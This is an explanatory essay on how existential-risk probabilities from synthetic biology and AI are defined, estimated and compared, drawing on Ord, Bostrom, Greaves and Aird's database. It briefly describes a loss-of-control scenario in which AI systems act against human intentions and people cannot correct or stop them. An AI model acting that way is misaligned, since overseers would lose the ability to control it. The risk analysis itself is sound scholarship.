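# Estimating the Probability of Existential Catastrophe from Synthetic Biology and AI This Century

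## What a probability of existential catastrophe means

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Examples include human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a terrible state of the world that nobody can ever end. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely such an event is, with much of their attention on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI). They often give a single probability that one of these technologies will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Published estimates differ widely because people disagree about the technologies and also use the same words for different questions. Readers therefore need to know which question an estimate answers before they can interpret it.

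### The two technologies

Synthetic biology is the design, construction and modification of genetic material and organisms. Biologists can build an entire virus from a record of its genetic code, and they can alter the genes of living organisms with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Skills that serve medicine could also produce a germ that spreads more easily or kills more often than natural ones. These skills can spread quickly. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, says in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* that undergraduates in science competitions reproduced CRISPR work within two years of its invention. Harm can also be accidental. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice created a mousepox virus that killed all the unprotected mice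 and half of the vaccinated ones.

Artificial intelligence refers to computer systems that do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as writing, planning or programming. Worries about existential catastrophe centre on systems that would surpass people at most such work and pursue goals independently. Ord points out that whether gorillas flourish depends on human choices, because humans are better at solving problems and cooperating. He argues that if people build systems that surpass them in these abilities, those systems will determine the future unless people make good efforts to prevent it. The outcome he fears, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, is usually called loss of control.

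### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined the catastrophe itself as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), the book discussed in the interview, sorts such catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a form with little or no value.

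Extinction, such as from an asteroid impact that killed every human being, is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that ruled the whole world forever would be another, though billions of people might live under it. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds the case of a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors remain at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. She also points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, since humans might evolve into another species or give way to successors with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling. And because physical processes will eventually make life impossible, the concern is extinction that comes too early.

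A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. One common threshold is 10 percent of everyone alive. The Black Death may have reached it. Ord says it killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. European civilization did not collapse. Bostrom also counts a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted only a decade as recoverable catastrophes. Engineered diseases could plausibly cause many disasters of this size for each one that ended humanity's prospects, so a survey about global catastrophe and one about existential catastrophe should not produce similar numbers.

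The word "potential" is hard to define. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. It seems wrong not to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe. But if humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because an excellent future is still possible. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. She suggests 90 percent as the fraction, and accepts that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

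The choice of fraction determines which scenarios count toward the total in an estimate. Ethical views also affect which scenarios count. Greaves notes that some philosophers give reducing suffering such strong priority over happiness that they may not regard early extinction as bad, and they would need another benchmark for what counts as a catastrophe. The probability that humans die out by a given date does not depend on ethics in this way, which is a good reason to ask for it separately, even though it leaves out the permanent dictatorship.

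### Probability as degree of belief

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting fires in many similar houses. Nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe this way, because none has happened and humanity can lose its whole future only once. Milder versions of some disasters do provide evidence. Bostrom gives the example that astronomers can learn something about large meteor impacts from small ones, but he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

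A probability of existential catastrophe is a credence, a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 10 percent is as confident that the event will happen as that they would draw the only black ball from a bag of ten. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". He had no series of earlier missile crises from which to calculate a frequency, so he was expressing how likely war seemed to him, given what he knew.

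A credence can be reasonable even when the event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which scientists now know could not have happened. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans created, because the chance was not zero given what people knew then, and people have to decide using the knowledge they have. A new experiment or argument can therefore raise or lower an estimate without changing the danger itself.

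Greaves distinguishes the confidence someone happens to feel, which mood might affect, from evidential probability, which is roughly the confidence it would be rational to have given the available evidence. A serious forecaster tries to estimate the evidential probability. Because people have different evidence, a scientist who knows of a secret weapons programme and an outsider who does not may both reason well and reach different numbers. Philosophers also dispute whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability.

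Betting odds, a common way to measure credences, can't be used for existential catastrophe. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. The remaining option is to ask people for their estimates, which are rough. Ord says his own are rough too, but he defends stating them because one person may call a risk "tiny" and another call it "important" when both have 1 percent in mind.

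### What survival implies about natural risk

For natural dangers there is one firm piece of evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and in that time no asteroid, volcano or disease has wiped it out. Suppose that nature carried the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving one century is then 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving all of them is

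(1 − *r*)^2000

With a natural risk of 1 percent per century, the chance that humanity would have survived to the present is about 2 in a billion. With 0.1 percent it is 13.5 percent, and with 0.01 percent it is 82 percent. A risk of 1 percent is almost impossible to reconcile with the fact that humans are here, while 0.01 percent is easily compatible with it. Ord uses this reasoning in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* to dismiss a natural risk as high as 1 percent. The method needs no list of hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered.

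The fullest version comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but excluded. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they propose this as a tighter limit, with modest confidence. Over a century, the two rates imply extinction risks of about 0.7 percent and 0.11 percent. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the tighter limit falls to 1 in 870,000 per year. All these rates are upper bounds on extinction. The one-in-a-million and one-in-ten figures are chances of survival given an assumed rate, and deriving a credence about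 the rate itself also requires a prior view of which rates are plausible.

A well-known objection to the whole argument is that it is subject to an observer-selection effect, a bias that arises because some histories leave nobody to observe them. If humans needed nearly 200,000 years to develop writing and science, then anyone able to date fossils would find a long past behind them, however dangerous that past had been, so the long record would not be evidence of safety.

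Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with a set of models. In the simplest, a species has the same chance every year of becoming able to study its past. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that this ability typically takes a million years to develop. A few species would still acquire it before they died out, but they would do so after about 1,000 years and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In this model, the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two.

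The objection does succeed if the ability cannot come early, for example if it always takes 195,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, a species would last 200,000 years only by extraordinary luck, with odds they put at 1 in 200 million (their formula gives about 1 in 500 million). Anyone who explains our survival by such luck must also believe that modern humans were even less likely to develop science within their first ten thousand years, which they call "exceptionally overconfident". This judgment about prehistory is not proven, but they have some evidence for it. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The ceilings also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans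 of other human species. That evidence is less open to the objection, since scientists could have found those fossils whatever the rates had been.

The reply supports the argument only for natural risk, not for new technologies, because the formula assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Nobody could engineer a virus or build an AI system during almost all of the 2,000 centuries, so surviving them is no evidence about the risk from either. Less than a century has passed since the first atomic bomb, and such a short record rules out very little. If the risk were 10 percent per century, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a single century.

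Natural diseases fall in between, since air travel now spreads them faster than in the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can still use the ceilings to argue that anyone who claims a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must explain how modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest ceiling. No such baseline exists for engineered organisms or AI.

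### Why two estimates may not be comparable

Two careful credences about the same technology may concern different things, most obviously different outcomes. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, so the same person should give it a lower or equal probability. The evidence differs too. The survival argument, for instance, is much weaker for an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Over the roughly 100 centuries since farming began, a 1 percent risk per century would still have left a 37 percent chance of no such collapse.

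The period an estimate covers is easier to overlook. In the conversation at EA Global, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked Ord about the next hundred years, and Ord gave a figure for "this century", which then had 82 years left. Converting between the two periods requires the annual hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is constant, a 10 percent risk over the 100 years from 2026 becomes about 7.5 percent by the end of 2100. That correction is small for rough figures, but it is larger for anyone who expects the most dangerous years to fall after 2100 and close to zero for anyone who expects them soon.

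Assumptions about prevention can make a much larger difference. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks includes his belief that humanity has a good chance of starting to manage these risks well, particularly later in the century. If he knew that it would not, he said, his figure would be more like one in two or one in three. These higher figures, two to three times the original, are conditional probabilities, meaning that they apply only if the assumption of poor management is true. A low estimate like Ord's is therefore a poor argument against spending on prevention, because it already includes the effect of some of that prevention.

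## The range of 0 to 10 percent and other published estimates

Suppose a philosopher puts the probability that synthetic biology or AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century at "0 to 10 percent". This estimate is hard to use because it could express quite different beliefs, and two people could accept it and still disagree about the risk by a factor of three or more.

Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates lists one for AI alone of 0 to 10 percent over the next 100 years. It comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the foundation Global Challenges in 2015. More than 20 scientists contributed, according to Elektor Magazine's *Technology's Part In Existential Risk To Humanity*. The report estimates how likely each of twelve dangers is to have an "infinite impact", meaning that civilization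 collapses and never recovers or that all human life ends. This is slightly narrower than existential catastrophe because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship. For synthetic biology, Aird lists a single figure from the same report, a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

### What the range could mean

The philosopher may have given a range because no single credence seemed adequate. Perhaps 0.5 percent and 8 percent both seem defensible, 30 percent does not, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one defensible number over another. Some philosophers think that evidence can fail to support one exact probability. They would call the range an honest answer and say that giving a single number means claiming more knowledge than anyone has.

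Even so, the philosopher can hardly mean the lower limit literally. A credence of exactly 0 is certainty that the catastrophe cannot happen. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, multiplies the old odds by a factor that measures how strongly the new evidence favours the hypothesis, so odds of zero always stay at zero. Someone who began with a credence of 0 in loss of control would have to keep it even while watching AI systems take over. The "0" must therefore be a small number rounded down, and the answer does not show whether that number was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

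Alternatively, the philosopher may be reporting a disagreement among experts, some of whom think the risk is negligible while others put it at 1 in 10. Each expert then has a definite credence, and the range shows only the two extremes. The average would be about 1 percent if nine experts say almost 0 and one says 10 percent, or about 9 percent if the proportions are reversed. The limits also depend on which experts the philosopher asked. Aird lists AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's 2020 estimate of a 50 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and including him would widen the range to 0 to 50 percent.

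Or the answer may be a polite refusal to be precise, meaning roughly "probably not, but I wouldn't rule it out". In that case 10 percent is not a considered upper limit, and the philosopher might accept 12 percent just as readily. The range then has the same problem that Ord sees in words like "tiny" and "important", because it covers both a 1 in 10 chance of losing humanity's future, which would be an emergency, and a 1 in 100,000 chance, which might not be.

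It is also unclear whether the range applies to the two technologies together or to each separately. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent.

### The average inside the range

People deciding how much to spend on prevention usually need a single probability, which they can get by averaging over their uncertainty. Someone who thinks 2 percent and 8 percent are equally likely to be right should give the catastrophe a 5 percent probability. For a range of 0 to 10 percent, the average depends on how the philosopher spreads confidence across the range.

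If every value between 0 and 10 percent is equally likely to be right, the average is 5 percent. But the philosopher may be unsure even of the order of magnitude, and may think the right figure is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent or between 1 and 10 percent. When confidence is even across orders of magnitude from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, the average is

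(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *a* at 0.01 percent and *b* at 10 percent, this is 9.99 divided by 6.91, or about 1.45 percent. That is less than a third of the other average, although the upper limit is the same.

Neither way of spreading confidence is neutral. If the philosopher treats all values as equally likely, they are 90 percent confident that the risk is above 1 percent, which is a strong opinion for someone who claims to know little. Treating all orders of magnitude as equally likely makes the philosopher two-thirds confident that the risk is below 1 percent, and also requires choosing a lowest value, because the formula does not work with zero.

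Lowering the lowest value a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent, reduces the average only from 1.45 to 0.87 percent. In the original calculation, about 90 percent of the average comes from the values between 1 and 10 percent. Evidence about whether the risk could be several percent is therefore much more useful than evidence about how small it might be. The beliefs behind the original calculation also have a midpoint of only 0.3 percent, with the right figure equally likely to be above or below it. Two philosophers who shared these beliefs could seem to disagree by a factor of almost five if one reported the midpoint and the other reported the average.

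### Estimates of the total risk

Most authors give a single number, often for the risk from all causes together. Aird's database includes such figures from the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Aird had not properly read the originals by Leslie, Rees and Bostrom when he entered their numbers, and he warns that it is often hard to be sure what an author was estimating.

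| Author | Published | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Human extinction | Next five centuries | 30 percent or more |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | Probably 25 percent or more |
| Rees | 2003 | End of our present civilization | To the end of this century | 50 percent or more |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 100 years | 0 to 10 percent |
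| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1 percent |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2120 | 1 in 10 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | To 2120 | 1 in 30 |

Some of the disagreement among these estimates arises because they cover different periods and outcomes. Leslie's 30 percent is almost double Ord's 1 in 6, but it covers five centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, that is 6.9 percent per century, less than half of Ord's figure. Bostrom set no deadline, so his 25 percent is compatible with almost any risk this century. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it would be 2.8 percent per century. Rees's even odds are for the survival of our present civilization, not for avoiding existential catastrophe.

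Annual figures can look misleadingly small beside the numbers in the table. Aird records a 2009 estimate by Willard Wells that the probability of extinction was 0.3 to 0.4 percent per year. A constant probability of 0.35 percent per year amounts to about 30 percent over a century.

The gap between MacAskill and Ord is harder to explain. They helped to start the effective altruism movement together, and they estimated the same outcome over similar periods at about the same time. Aird converts MacAskill's 1 percent to 1.25 percent for a full century, and Ord's figure is still 13 times as high. If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. At 1 percent per century, the chance would be 90 percent. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that such a dangerous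 period could last only a handful of centuries, because either people will reduce the risk or they will fail. Someone who accepts MacAskill's figure could expect the period to last much longer.

### Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics

Ord gets his 1 in 10 for AI by combining a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of the future. His 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics covers much of what people fear from synthetic biology. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance of escaping both:

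1 − (9/10 × 29/30) = 0.13

So Ord's answer to the question put to the philosopher would be about 13 percent, just above the range. Assuming independence makes little difference. The total would be 13.3 percent if the two catastrophes could never both happen, and 10 percent if an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity's potential only in futures where AI would also have done so.

The rest of Ord's 1 in 6 comes mostly from dangers that are less well defined. Aird lists 1 in 30 for human-made risks that nobody has foreseen, 1 in 50 for other human-made risks such as nanotechnology, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Ord had told Wiblin (2017), in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, that in most periods people trying to list the greatest dangers would have missed most of them. But he thought unknown technologies might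 contribute less risk this century than AI or synthetic biology, because humanity may have become more careful by the time they arrive.

If all these risks are independent, they combine to about 18 percent, slightly more than the 16.7 percent that 1 in 6 implies. Ord would probably not be troubled by the mismatch, since he writes that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". RNZ's *What is the greatest threat to humanity?* describes the 1 in 6 as his judgement call and not the product of elaborate calculations. If 1 in 10 for AI is also only an order of magnitude, it stands for anything from about 3 to 30 percent, which overlaps with the philosopher's range. The main difference is that Ord has said where in the range his best guess lies.

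Ord's total has been stable. In 2017 he told Wiblin the risk for this century was 1 in 6 and compared it to Russian roulette. He gave the same figure in 2018, when he put the risk for the whole twentieth century at about 1 in 100. Aird lists it again in 2020 for the period to 2120, so Ord did not raise it to allow for the extra years. All three figures come from one person's judgement, so they are not separate findings.

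The figure for biology was less settled at first. In 2017 Ord used a 1 percent risk from synthetic biology to illustrate a point about war between great powers, but he said the numbers in the example were made up. A year later he put the risk from biotechnology at a half or a quarter of the risk from AI, and in the 2020 figures it is a third.

Ord has since revisited his assessment in an essay, *The Precipice Revisited*. He now thinks climate change poses less existential risk than he had believed, because new evidence makes the most extreme scenarios unlikely, as Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports. Part of that change comes from better knowledge of how strongly temperatures respond to emissions, rather than from efforts to lower the risk. He also thinks nuclear war is more likely to start than he did before. Neither change affects his total much, because he had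 given each danger only 1 in 1,000. Removing the climate risk entirely or doubling the nuclear risk would move his 1 in 6 by about a tenth of a percentage point. A large change would have to come from AI, engineered pandemics or the unforeseen risks.

### How far apart the estimates for AI are

Estimates of the risk from AI alone differ even more than estimates of the total. In Aird's database, they range from Shlegeris's 50 percent to the 0.05 percent that James Fodor gave in a 2020 reply to Ord. Fodor considered only catastrophes in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and left out misuse of AI by people. He wrote that his estimates "should not be taken very seriously" and that he gave them largely to show how much he disagreed with Ord. His estimate for extinction from engineered pandemics is 0.0002 percent.

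Two estimates can have the same value but measure different things. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in 2019 that failure to align AI, meaning failure to make its goals match what people intend, reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. This is a loss of expected value, while Ord's 1 in 10 is a probability of catastrophe, so the matching numbers don't show that the two agree. A 20 percent chance of losing half the future's value, for example, would also produce a 10 percent loss. Christiano added that he had made the number up and would give different numbers if someone asked him again.

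An unstated assumption may explain why Armstrong gave two different estimates. In a 2014 interview, a year before he and Pamlin published their range of 0 to 10 percent, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half. Aird was unsure exactly what Armstrong meant, but Armstrong may have been assuming that superintelligent AI would be built. If so, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe once it exists is compatible with the 2015 range only if the chance of building it within 100 years is no more than 20 percent. For a one-third chance of catastrophe, the limit is 30 percent. Someone who accepted the 2014 figures but thought superintelligent AI was almost certain to arrive this century would therefore have to reject the 2015 range. Armstrong may instead have changed his mind, since he said that his number "fluctuates a lot".

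Averaging the estimates does not remove these problems. Aird converted eight estimates of total risk into risks per century and got a mean of 18.2 percent and a median of 17.6 percent, both close to Ord's figure. But the eight range from 1.25 to 51 percent, and some are for extinction, while others are for existential catastrophe or the end of present civilization. Aird cautions that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so even if the estimates agreed more closely, that would be weak evidence that they were right.

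He last updated the database in May 2020, and some of the people whose estimates it includes have learned a lot since then. MacAskill later told 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and now took quite seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. His 1 percent estimate predates that change and may no longer reflect his view.

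## How the estimate depends on how capable the technology becomes

Every estimate of the risk from a technology depends on a forecast of what that technology will be able to do, whether or not the author states one. Two people who agree about the dangers can give very different estimates because they expect different rates of progress. For example, when MacAskill came to expect human-level AI sooner, he had a reason to revise his estimate even if he thought such AI would be just as dangerous as before.

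### The general formula

To separate the forecast of capability from the judgement about danger, an estimator can list the levels of capability that a technology might reach by the end of the century. The list must cover every possibility without overlaps, so that exactly one level will turn out to be the highest that the technology reaches. The total risk is then

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(level) × P(catastrophe | level)

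where Σ means "add up the products for all the levels" and the vertical bar means "given".

P(level) is a technology forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Each level must be defined by what the technology allows people, or the system itself, to do. For example, the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* distinguishes AI that can help experts acquire and deploy biological weapons from AI that can help novices do so. Its author believed that AI could already help experts, and gave late 2025 as the median date for helping novices. That date has passed, but people can still disagree about whether AI has reached the level, because an AI's high score on a written test does not necessarily mean that a novice using it would succeed in a laboratory.

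P(catastrophe | level) is the probability of a catastrophe if the technology reaches that level and goes no further. It has to account for everything else that affects the risk, such as how many people can use the technology, what they want, and how well others can defend themselves.

Researchers have asked experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, though for a much smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if large language models, the AI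 systems behind chatbots, had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

Suppose someone puts the annual risk at 0.3 percent if the models lack these abilities and 1.5 percent if they have them, and thinks there is an even chance that the models will acquire them. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 percent. If the models then acquire the abilities, the estimate should rise to 1.5 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous the abilities are. The fivefold increase may not apply to existential catastrophe, since an epidemic with 100,000 deaths kills only about one person in 80,000.

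Risk also need not rise in proportion to capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* discusses a randomized trial of how access to large language models affects people's laboratory skills. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. After seeing the actual trial's results, which were based on models from mid-2025, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of such an outbreak in 2028.

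### An invented example

The table gives an invented example with three levels of capability. The three forecasters agree about the danger at each level and disagree only about how far the technology will advance.

| Highest level reached | Risk at that level | Middle forecast | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Advanced | 1% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
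| Extreme | 20% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| **Total risk** | | **6.4%** | **2.3%** | **12.3%** |

In the middle forecast, the advanced level contributes 40 percent of 1 percent, or 0.4 percent, and the extreme level contributes 30 percent of 20 percent, or 6 percent. The fast forecast's total is more than five times the slow forecast's. Most of each total comes from the extreme level, so the most useful evidence is about whether the technology will reach that level and what would happen if it did.

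Two people can also disagree and still reach the same total. Someone with the slow forecast would arrive at 6.4 percent if they thought the extreme level carried a 61 percent risk instead of 20 percent. If a breakthrough then made the extreme level certain, the middle forecaster's estimate would jump to 20 percent and this person's to 61 percent.

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI has this form with only two levels, and it leaves out any risk from AI that does not surpass humanity. The philosopher's 0 to 10 percent might similarly mean almost 0 if progress stalls and 10 percent if it continues. In that case the range reflects different assumptions about progress, not uncertainty about the danger, and a forecast of progress would turn it into a single number. If progress were equally likely to stall or continue, that number would be about 5 percent.

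### When the capability arrives

A capability that arrives early leaves more time for a catastrophe before the end of the century. Suppose that once the capability exists, the annual hazard is a constant *h*. Over *n* years, the risk is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, a capability that arrives in 2040 creates a risk of 5.8 percent by 2100. If it arrives in 2080, the risk is 2.0 percent. Someone who thinks these two dates equally likely should estimate the risk at 3.9 percent. The two risks differ partly because the estimate stops at 2100, while a capability that arrives in 2080 and stays dangerous will go on threatening people after that.

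The hazard may not stay constant, however. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes periods of vulnerability that begin when someone discovers an easy means of destruction and end when affordable protection appears. If complete protection takes ten years to develop, a hazard of 0.1 percent per year adds up to about 1 percent, whether the ten years begin in 2040 or 2080. The length of the dangerous period then matters more than its starting date. Loss of control over AI could follow this pattern too, if most of the danger falls in the years when people first build systems more capable than themselves.

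Delaying a dangerous technology can reduce the risk if work on protection continues. Bostrom notes that even a month could matter if each month without a defence carries a significant risk. If the risk is 0.1 percent per year, one less month of exposure lowers the total risk by about 1 in 12,000.

### Defences, access and warnings

Technological progress also improves defences, so more capability does not always mean more danger. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* argues generally that this century's breakthroughs will also provide powerful solutions to many of humanity's greatest challenges. Bostrom's examples of mainly protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks, strengthening public health systems and improving air filters. In the invented example, if defences reduced the risk at the extreme level from 20 to 5 percent, the middle forecaster's total would fall from 6.4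 to 1.9 percent.

The defences have to be ready in time, so Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. He warns that this can't remove every danger, because in some areas destruction may keep the advantage however far technology advances. He says there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons.

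The risk at a given level of capability also depends on how many people can use the technology. Bostrom suggests that a dangerous technique might at first require special equipment and expertise, and that several years could pass before an average person could master it. During those years, laboratories could screen the few people with access. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. If the proportion is exactly one in a million, a group of 10,000 specialists has a 1 percent chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to 63 percent for a million users and is close to 100 percent for 100 million.

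The estimate also depends on how much harm each user can do. Bostrom imagines one world where a team of five semi-skilled people can build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and another where a similar team can, in the same time, make a disease that can kill billions. Most cities might well survive in the first world, but he expects that civilization in the second would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough to end it.

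Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people with destructive motives could lower this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. His reason is that nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology. Halving a number changes it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 6 percent of an uncertainty range five orders wide.

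People also respond to warnings. A small disaster might lead governments to restrict a technology before it reaches the next level. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support extreme measures to prevent more attacks. But he doubts that people would reliably act in time. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Countries did better with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some dangers might come with almost no warning. If a blogger worked out how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to react.

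Warnings also link the two factors in the formula, because fast progress leaves less time to learn from small disasters. Someone who expects fast progress therefore has some reason to expect more danger at the extreme level too. If the fast forecaster in the invented example raises the estimated risk at that level from 20 to 30 percent, and the slow forecaster lowers it to 10, their totals become 18.3 and 1.3 percent, which widens their disagreement from fivefold to fourteenfold.

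### When the two technologies interact

Separate estimates for synthetic biology and AI can miss a danger that requires both. In another invented example, each technology has a 50 percent chance of reaching an advanced level. If both do, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent; otherwise it is zero. If the two technologies progress independently, there is a 25 percent chance that both reach the advanced level, and the risk is 2.5 percent. If AI does so much of the biological research that the two always advance together, that chance is 50 percent and the risk is 5 percent, even though the forecast for each technology on its own is the same.

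AI could also speed up vaccine design, which would lower the risk. Anyone who adds an estimate for AI to one for synthetic biology has to decide where to count a pandemic engineered with the help of AI. The total will be too high if both estimates include it, and will omit it if researchers leave it out of each because they expect the other to cover it.

### Capabilities that nobody has foreseen

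A list of capability levels can include only those that someone has thought of. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and in the simplest version they have no idea of its colour beforehand.

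Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Hundreds of individuals might each have destroyed a city, and he thinks it was luck that a bomb is so much harder to make.

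Experts can also misjudge a technology they are studying closely. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they change how they govern the world. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

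Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if the existential risk is low. The hypothesis also has no time limit, and the black ball might not appear for centuries. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

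People have already drawn a great many balls without finding a black one, which is good evidence that black balls were rare among past inventions. If 1 in every 100 major inventions were black, the chance of drawing 1,000 without finding one would be about 0.004 percent. This record is much weaker evidence about the future, because some inventions become possible only after others, and later ones may give people far more power. Bostrom also revises the comparison so that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colour. DNA synthesis machines, for instance, already look risky enough that he advises people to think twice before speeding up their development.

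An estimator can allow for surprises by adding a term to the sum. A 5 percent chance that an unforeseen capability arrives this century, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, would add 1 percentage point. Little evidence supports these numbers, but leaving the term out is the same as setting it to zero. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for human-made risks that nobody has foreseen is a term of this kind.

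Bostrom argues that a general defence against technologies that would let anyone cause mass destruction would need worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that such technologies exist but rejects this recommendation. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. Surveillance meant to prevent one existential catastrophe might therefore make another, a permanent dictatorship, more likely, and an estimate of the total risk should include that possibility.

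### Multiplying many steps

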